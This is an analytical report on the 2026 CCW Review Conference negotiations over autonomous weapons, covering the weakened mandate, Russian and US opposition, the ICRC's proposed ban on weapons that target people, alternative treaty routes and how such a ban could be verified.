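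A General Assembly resolution is only a recommendation, though, and a government can vote for one without wanting a treaty. A better measure is Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count from the middle of the Review Conference. According to the legal news site Jurist, the 98 states support negotiating a binding instrument or are open to it. Part of the increase from September, when 76 states supported negotiations, may come from counting governments that were only open to them.

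A government could be one of the 98 and still reject the ICRC's ban.

### Two timetables for a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the more ambitious proposal. It would mandate 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol due at the parties' annual meeting that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold's reporting on the conference is the most detailed, but he writes for Spoiler Alert, a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

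Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the timetable provided for 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, when the draft protocol would be due. Schialer and the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, began discussing it privately with delegations on 28 October.

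Schialer's plan allowed more days in total than the faster plan. Both allowed little time, since the expert group had needed 30 days to agree on non-binding elements. The negotiators of the mine ban had been faster, but no opponent could block their text.

Both plans were for a binding protocol. The seven countries listed no specific prohibitions. They wanted negotiators to build on the expert group's work, especially the set of elements, which contains no ban on targeting people. Supporters of the ban would therefore have had to propose it during the negotiations.

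The United States wanted neither timetable. It preferred voluntary, non-binding norms, according to Jurist.

Expectations for the conference were low. Two days before it began, Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, did not expect Russia and the United States to accept legal restrictions in the CCW, and said she would be "very surprised" if they did. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments to agree on binding rules "before it is too late". Deen reported that Guterres, in a video message to the conference, asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The words "prohibitions and restrictions" were still in the draft at 2 a.m. on the final day.

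### The dispute over observers

The conference almost failed to reach the subject of autonomous weapons. On 12 and 13 November, the parties to the existing protocols on explosive remnants of war and on mines and booby traps held their annual meetings. Both meetings ended without an agenda. Russia had refused to agree to one unless the parties restricted when observers could speak, according to Løvold (2026), *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*.

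Russia was complaining about the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. A Russian representative accused the EU of abusing its observer status "to politicise the discussion". Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole observer segment would have to stop.

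Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and Germany and other EU members argued that it would "upend the powers" of the president. Britain said that moving observers to the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States also objected to the Russian conditions, although it agreed with Russia about a treaty.

The ICRC also attends as an observer. Under Russia's conditions, one government's complaint about the EU could have silenced the ICRC as well.

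Russia was not the only country irritated with the EU. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that many delegations see the EU as "disruptive" and "hypocritical" because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. That may explain the resentment, but it hardly justifies letting any one party end everyone else's speaking time.

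Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda on 16 November. Rauf says the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. In his view, this deprived the conference of its mandate to review the convention.

The CCW cannot settle a procedural dispute by majority vote, as many international bodies can. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, writes that consensus there has changed from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". That requirement let Russia hold up talks on autonomous weapons over an unrelated dispute. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) still reported Russian obstruction on the Friday afternoon.

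### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text from there until Saturday morning:

| When | Wording under discussion | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty for the states that join |
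| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the task and the form in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" | A treaty that mostly restates existing law |
| Friday night | First a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same mixture without the presumption | A treaty at first, then probably one, then only some binding content |
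| About 2.00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Form open, but some bans and limits expected |
| By 3.30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Form and content both open |

Løvold is the only source for most of these steps, because the delegates met behind closed doors, but other accounts support the last ones. Rauf also says that the parties chose "elaborate" over "negotiate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms the choice of "elaborate". The Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), reported that talks on a treaty mandate collapsed just before 5 a.m. because of Russian objections.

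In his headline, Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally, which goes slightly further than his evidence. He describes both countries weakening the text on Thursday, but attributes the last two changes only to Russia. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States also opposed a treaty mandate, but never had to veto one alone because Russia refused it too.

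### What the changes mean in law

The most important change was from "protocol" to "instrument". A protocol to the CCW is a treaty, but an "instrument" need not be binding. The drafters dropped the word "protocol" and then the presumption that the instrument would be one. The mandate therefore no longer guaranteed binding rules, even before Russia's final objection to the word "negotiate".

The change of verb matters less than the headlines suggested. International courts have interpreted a duty to negotiate as a duty to try in good faith to reach agreement, but not to succeed. The conference's mandate probably would not have created even that duty, and no state would have had to join the resulting treaty. "Elaborate" means to work out a text in detail, and diplomats sometimes use it for treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which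 the Assembly adopted in 2024. Unlike that committee's mandate, the CCW's new mandate combines the weaker verb with a noun that leaves open whether the result will be a treaty.

Still, the word "negotiate" would have helped supporters of a treaty politically. If a government had come without proposals or refused to discuss legal obligations, they could have accused it of not doing what it had agreed to do. A government that has agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument can more easily spend two years on definitions.

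The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more for the ICRC's ban than the verb does. If those words had stayed, supporters of the ban could have said that the instrument had to prohibit something, though not necessarily weapons that target people. Without them, a government can argue that guidance on good practice would fulfil the mandate. The phrase Russia objected to is very close to the convention's full title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". The final wording still allows an instrument that contains a ban.

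Friday's draft posed a different problem for the ICRC because it allowed the progressive development of law only "where appropriate". Progressive development means making new rules, while codification means writing down rules that already bind states. The ICRC's proposed ban goes beyond existing law, so it would have counted as development, and an opponent could have argued that it was not appropriate.

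Both of the last two versions included the words "by consensus", so Russia or the United States could have rejected any paragraph even under a mandate to negotiate prohibitions. The majority lost a shared statement of purpose on the last night, but it lost less than it would have in a body that votes, because it never had the power to adopt a treaty over the opponents' objections.

### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

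The expert group now has two years to write the instrument. Jurist reports that the group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide. That decision also requires consensus, so an opponent could let the group finish a text and still prevent it from becoming a protocol.

The group's earlier mandates show how far the talks have moved:

- In December 2021, the parties asked it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the UN (2022).
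- In November 2023, they asked it to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as the UN (2025) records.
- In November 2026, they asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The group therefore has to produce a whole instrument for the first time, after five years of working on measures and elements. This is progress, but it is small given that about 100 governments wanted the conference to start treaty negotiations. The 2021 mandate also used "elaborate", so the word was not new on the last night. Thursday's alternative, "consider and formulate", would have repeated the verbs used in 2023.

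The Guardian reported that the CCW has made no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years. This is true if it means rules on particular weapons, the last of which were the laser ban of 1995 and the amended mines protocol of 1996. The parties also adopted a protocol in 2003, but it deals mainly with clearing up explosives after a war.

### Why the opponents refused

According to Jurist, Russia argued at the conference that IHL already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited a 2024 working paper in which it said the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Reuters (2026) had reported in March that the United States also opposed new binding rules because it considered existing law sufficient.

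This argument does not fully explain Russia's refusal. Friday's draft would mainly have restated existing law, and Russia could have blocked any new rule it disliked, so a government that objected only to new obligations might have accepted those terms. Russia seems to have wanted to avoid any process that might lead to a binding text, even one it could stop later. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation had given a simpler reason, insisting that Moscow had not authorized agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates thought this was a tactic, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was.

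The voluntary norms that the United States preferred would have the same weakness as its national policy, since any government could later drop them.

Israel also opposed the treaty proposal, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The report doesn't give Israel's reasons, but it groups Israel with the United States and Russia as big arms producers, which suggests a motive but doesn't establish one.

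### How others judged the result

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a press release. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) includes the release alongside a Swiss news report with a much gloomier opening. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could look half empty. Guterres, who had wanted a treaty by the end of the year, leaves office then without one.

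A diplomat who attended told Reuters that the military powers had raised many obstacles, but that a protocol was still possible and the mandate was at least short. This is a fair description of the text. The Swiss ministry's phrase is harder to defend unless one compares the result with earlier mandates, or with Monday, when the conference could not agree on its agenda.

The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both criticisms are accurate, since the mandate leaves the form of the instrument unclear and postpones the decision on it. In August the ICRC had been willing to start negotiations from a draft that left out its proposed ban, so the conference fell short of even the ICRC's modest terms.

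Campaigners were harsher about the result. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" and, according to Jurist, also criticised the delay to prohibitions on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

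"Empty" is right about the content, because the parties have not committed themselves to any prohibition. It is less fair to the procedure, because the group now has to write an instrument and any government may propose that it include a ban on targeting people. But the proposal would need the consent of Russia, which had just refused to let the mandate mention prohibitions.

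## 3 December 2026: the call and the routes now open

Twelve days after the Review Conference ended, the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions*. Its subtitle refers to "the urgent need to revisit a specific prohibition" on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The article came out on 3 December, the date on which governments began signing the mine ban treaty in 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008.

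The word "revisit" fits because the ICRC has proposed the ban repeatedly since 2021. But governments had hardly debated it in Geneva, so in practice they would be discussing it properly for the first time.

The article is also narrower than the ICRC's first response to the conference. On 20 November the ICRC renewed its call for binding rules on autonomous weapons in general, while the article's title names only one of the two bans the ICRC wants.

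The ICRC runs the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog but also publishes outside authors there, so an article on it does not necessarily state ICRC policy. An earlier example, *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), draws on humanitarian work in the Global South. It calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest, and warns that automated force would fall hardest on those least able to build or resist it. The distinction matters little for the December article, because the ban in its title has been ICRC policy for five years.

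The ICRC (2026) had explained in its legal position paper why a ban was urgent, noting that some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely developed the weapon. In its paper for governments before the conference, the ICRC (2026) warned that the risks would be far harder to contain after wide deployment.

That second paper also disputes the idea that advanced technology spares civilians, arguing that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a fair reply to general promises about precision, but it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons in particular, because people chose most of the targets in those wars.

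No public reply from a government had emerged by 5 December, but two days is too short a time to conclude anything from that.

### Human control in the speeches of November

Spoljaric (2026) set out a broader principle than the ban in *ICRC president*, her speech to the UN Security Council on 24 November. According to the speech's title, no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". The principle applies to weapons that attack tanks as well as those that attack people. It is also easier to accept than the ban, because a commander who chose the area and the time might claim to control a weapon that then picked out soldiers by itself.

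At the same debate, Guterres told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports. He said its members had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. The Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security had met for the first time on 18 November, during the Review Conference in Geneva.

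In theory, the Council could impose binding rules on autonomous weapons that target people, rather than only debate them. In 2004 it required every UN member to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the United States and Russia can each veto a resolution, and they would be very unlikely to accept a binding ban on their own armies after keeping that ban out of a non-binding text.

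The two largest military powers also discussed human control that month. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

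Bessent's version comes closest to the ICRC's concern. If a person had to take part in each decision to strike, no army could use an autonomous weapon against anyone. But a commander who switches on a drone is also "involved" in a military decision. The Pentagon's directive already calls for human judgement while allowing autonomous weapons to target people.

China's phrase could be interpreted just as loosely. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features. Two were that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it killed regardless of the target. A sentry gun that had an off switch and fired only at human figures would not fit that description.

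On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). Burnham was worried mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

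As reported, none of these government statements singled out weapons that target people. But they make it harder for the same governments to argue in Geneva, as the United States did in March, that "human control" is an unacceptable term. A diplomat who supports the ban could reasonably ask Washington and Beijing what their leaders meant.

### Five routes to a ban

The ICRC would accept a CCW protocol or another binding treaty, so it has not tied its proposal to Geneva. Governments that agree with it could try the following routes, some of them at the same time:

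| Route | Steps | Voting rule | Who could block the ban | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | The group writes an instrument in 2027 and 2028; the parties decide whether to adopt it as a protocol | Consensus at both stages | Any of the 128 parties | States that join the protocol |
| CCW conference under Article 8 | A party proposes a protocol; the UN Secretary-General asks the others; a conference meets | A majority to call it, probably consensus to adopt a protocol | Probably any state that takes part | States that join the protocol |
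| UN General Assembly | The Assembly sets up a conference, which drafts a treaty | A majority or two-thirds in the Assembly; the conference has its own rules | No single state, if the rules allow a vote | States that join the treaty |
| Treaty among willing states | A few governments invite others, agree on an aim, then draft and sign | Whatever the participants choose | Nobody outside the process | States that join the treaty |
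| National law or declaration | A parliament passes a law or a government announces a policy | The country's own rules | Domestic opponents | That country |

Only the last of these could take effect within months. The others all end with each government deciding whether to join, and none would bind Russia or the United States without its consent.

### Through the expert group

Governments have already committed to the first route. Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official, told Deen that the conference had left the legal status and content of the instrument "deliberately ambiguous", so supporters would need consensus both that it should be binding and that it should ban autonomous weapons that target people.

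If they succeeded, the ban could enter into force quickly, because a CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states accept it. States that have joined remain bound towards one another even in a war where some of the fighting countries have not joined. This is an improvement on the St Petersburg Declaration, which lapsed for everyone as soon as an outsider entered the war.

The consensus rule also lets supporters of strong rules block weak ones. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China backed a draft CCW protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The draft would have banned only older models outright. It failed after about 50 states rejected it, mostly because they had already joined a treaty that banned nearly all of these weapons. Supporters of the ICRC's ban could likewise reject a protocol that expressly allowed autonomous attacks on people, but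 they could not use the same power to get the ban adopted.

Restoring the limit on targets from the December 2025 draft may be a more promising approach within the CCW. It would rule out most autonomous attacks on people without a clause containing the word "ban". But Russia and the United States removed much milder language in September, and it is hard to see why they would accept this limit.

### A conference that a majority can call

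States can start negotiations under the convention without consensus. In August, Stop Killer Robots reminded governments that they could use Article 8 if the Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate. Under that article, one or more states send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. He asks all the parties for their views, and if at least 65 of them agree, he convenes a negotiating conference. Every state may attend, including those outside the CCW.

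On paper, the proposal has enough votes. The campaign counted 66 parties in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, and the number had risen to 70 by September. But the proposal would fail if six of the 70 held back. These governments have not said they would call a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States. They have also just agreed to a two-year mandate, and some will want to wait until it ends.

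Adopting a protocol at the end of such a conference is a bigger difficulty. Article 8 provides that the conference adopts protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and the 1980 conference adopted the convention by consensus. An opponent could therefore take part for weeks and then block the result. The CCW's provision would probably prevail over the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because it is more specific. Supporters might still invoke that default, under which an international conference adopts a text by the vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting.

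The Article 8 route would get supporters past a refusal to negotiate, but perhaps no further. It would give them a conference whose only task was to write a protocol, and Russia could no longer object that it had not authorised "negotiations", since its authorisation would not be needed. Stop Killer Robots thinks the choice of forum matters less than getting started, and on that view Article 8 looks attractive. For the ban on targeting people, however, the voting rule at the end of the conference matters a great deal.

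### The General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. A majority can set up a conference to negotiate a treaty, although the UN Charter requires two-thirds of those voting on important questions, including recommendations about peace and security. If all 193 members voted, two-thirds would be 129. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had expressed support for a binding instrument. In November, it used a stricter measure and counted 98 that were ready, or at least open, to negotiate one. Only the August count would reach 129, but abstentions would lower the threshold because they do not count as votes.

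The Assembly has done this before, in two ways that would have different consequences for the ICRC's ban.

The first example is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. A UN conference negotiated it by consensus, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Governments could try the same with whatever text the CCW expert group produces by 2028, if one or two of them refuse it at the end. But diplomats would have spent two years adjusting that text to suit Russia and the United States, so it would be unlikely to contain a ban on targeting people.

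For the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Assembly instead called a conference that could decide by vote. In July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. Such a conference could write the ICRC's ban into a treaty from the start. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and most of them boycotted the talks. Countries with advanced military drones might likewise stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

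Nobody knows whether a majority in the Assembly would support the ban. The 163 countries that voted for the October resolution were not voting on the ban, and some had never taken a position on weapons that target people.

### A treaty among willing states

Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked. He compared this with the Oslo Process, which produced the treaty on cluster munitions. When the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway said it would organise its own. At a meeting in Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 states adopted one in Dublin in May 2008. The process took about as long as the expert group's new mandate will last.

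GRIP (2022), a peace research institute in Brussels, had already argued for negotiating outside the CCW. It said the CCW had been useful in the early stages but was no longer suited to producing rules that guarantee human control. It believed a treaty was achievable elsewhere if a state or group of states with enough diplomatic capacity showed real political will.

Canada played that role for mines and Norway for cluster munitions. For autonomous weapons, the obvious candidates are among the seven countries that proposed a one-year timetable in October. Austria wrote the first draft of the mine ban, and Ireland hosted the conference that adopted the cluster munitions treaty. Both have experience with such treaties, but they may not be willing to antagonize the United States.

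According to Rauf, whether pro-treaty governments try to negotiate a separate treaty will depend on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028. One reason to wait is that these governments accepted the new mandate, so Russia could blame them for the CCW's failure if they opened a rival process now. Another is that some NATO members might join a separate treaty only after two more years, once they were convinced that the Geneva talks were hopeless. But armies will keep developing these weapons in the meantime, and the ICRC's argument from blinding lasers depends on acting before armies rely on the weapons. Stop Killer Robots opposes waiting and told governments that one year of negotiation would be enough.

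The ban is most likely to get into a treaty by this route, because the organisers can decide the aim before inviting countries. But if they made the ban a condition of taking part, some of the 16 NATO members that supported negotiations in 2025 might stay away, while if they left it open, they could end up with another text that omitted it. The countries that left the mine treaty because of Russia would have the same reason to avoid a ban that Russia rejected.

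Alliances cause a further problem, since a country that joined the treaty might have to fight beside American units that used the banned weapon. The cluster munitions treaty lets its members take part in joint operations with states outside it, as long as they do not use the weapons themselves or expressly request their use when they control the choice of weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar clause to attract NATO members. It would also have to settle whether an ally may share the sensor data that another country's drones use to find people, a question that cluster bombs do not raise.

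### National laws and declarations

A government that wants the ban can pass it as national law without waiting for a treaty. Belgium outlawed anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, each two years before the treaty banning them. Such a law needs only a parliamentary majority, and no foreign government can block it.

A national law binds the country's own armed forces and can also forbid companies on its territory to make or export the weapon. That gives some countries more influence than the size of their armies suggests, especially those that make drones, cameras or chips. However, an army that gives up a weapon alone gets nothing in return. A parliament could soften this by making the law lapse if an enemy used anti-personnel autonomous weapons first, but the law would then stop protecting people in the war where they needed it.

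Declarations are quicker to agree but usually weaker. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It recommends safeguards but does not ban weapons that target people, and any government can withdraw from it. Burnham's compact would be similar in form. The G20 also works by consensus and includes Russia, China, India and the United States, so he would face the same objections as the diplomats in Geneva if he tried to include a ban.

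A declaration can be legally binding, however, if a government clearly means it to be. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing publicly that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A president or prime minister could similarly promise never to field autonomous weapons that target people. Such promises are rare because governments want to remain free to change their policies, but a few from countries with powerful armies would be better evidence of support for the ban than another UN resolution.

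### How anyone could check a ban on a software function

The ban would be hard to check whichever route succeeded. To show that a drone breaks the ban, an inspector would have to establish from the drone's software that it can attack without a person choosing the target and that its target profile represents people.

In principle, inspectors could test this directly by running the targeting software on a computer, feeding it thousands of images of people, vehicles and empty fields, and recording which ones triggered a strike order. They could then calculate a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single line. They could compare that code with the one from drones in the field to check whether the army was using the version they had tested.

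The sceptics' first argument is that inspectors would struggle to get access. Armies guard targeting software closely because an enemy who studied it could learn how to deceive it, so even a government with nothing to hide would have good reason to refuse an inspection. If inspectors did get in, technicians could load a different program the day after they left. Cheating would also be easier to conceal than under a missile treaty, because the state would only have to hide a file.

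Tracking the equipment would not help much either. The ICRC itself says autonomous weapons can be relatively cheap and easy to develop, with few technical barriers. Unlike nuclear weapons, they require no rare material that could be tracked, and the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was a commercial product.

A lawful drone may also need to recognise people. Suppose an army programs a drone to attack only trucks and to hold its fire if anyone is standing nearby. The drone can only follow the second instruction if it has software that detects people. A drone that attacks people could use the same software. An inspector who found this software would therefore learn little about whether the drone was meant to attack people, and a treaty that banned such software would make weapons more dangerous to civilians.

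Investigators can also look for evidence after an attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone's computer was not encrypted. But other manufacturers can encrypt the computer or have it erase itself. Investigators also need access to the wreckage, and in most wars one of the warring parties controls it.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, suggested in 2013 that armies could instead keep evidence of human control. For each attack, the army would store the video and the operator's commands, and hand over only a digital fingerprint of the record. If someone later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the army could open the record, and the fingerprint would show that nobody had changed it. This would protect military secrets until someone made an accusation. The scheme works well for an army that wants to prove its innocence, but a government that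 refused to keep records, or said it had lost them, would attract suspicion and might face no other consequence.

Enforcing a ban would take more than suspicion. Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises an argument by the legal researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz that current proposals leave a gap in accountability when a weapon operates without human control. It describes the 2024 Ukrainian test as having killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, but the manufacturer's word cannot support so firm a statement. If outsiders cannot confirm an attack that the maker describes in public, proving one that an army denied would be harder still.

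Opponents conclude that only honest armies would obey the ban. This objection is serious where jamming is heavy, because an army that broke the ban could keep attacking infantry with autonomous weapons after its radio links failed, while an enemy that obeyed it could not.

Supporters reply that most humanitarian weapons bans have operated without inspectors. The laser protocol has none. The mine treaty provides for fact-finding missions, but campaigners and researchers do most of the monitoring. These bans work largely because governments, soldiers and companies do not want to be associated with an illegal weapon.

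The ban would have this effect partly through weapons reviews. At present, a military lawyer reviewing a drone that attacks people has to ask whether commanders could use it lawfully in the circumstances its makers expect, and the answer is often arguable. Under the ban, the lawyer would ask whether the drone attacks people without anyone choosing them, and would reject it if it does. This would stop an official from approving a doubtful weapon in good faith, though it would not stop a government that had decided to cheat.

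Secrecy is also harder for an army than for a single programmer. To use such drones on a large scale, an army would have to order them, test them on human-shaped targets, write instructions and train operators. Hundreds of people would know, and some might talk. Secrecy is even harder for exporters, because they have to tell customers what the product does. STM advertised that the Kargu-2 could respond to people, and a ban would at least have given it a reason not to.

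There is some evidence that the stigma created by a weapons ban also affects countries that haven't joined it. The United States never joined the ban on cluster munitions, but in 2016 Textron, the last American company making them, announced that it would stop, citing the political climate as well as falling orders. The stigma did not prevent their use in 2023, when the United States sent old stocks to Ukraine, which was short of artillery shells.
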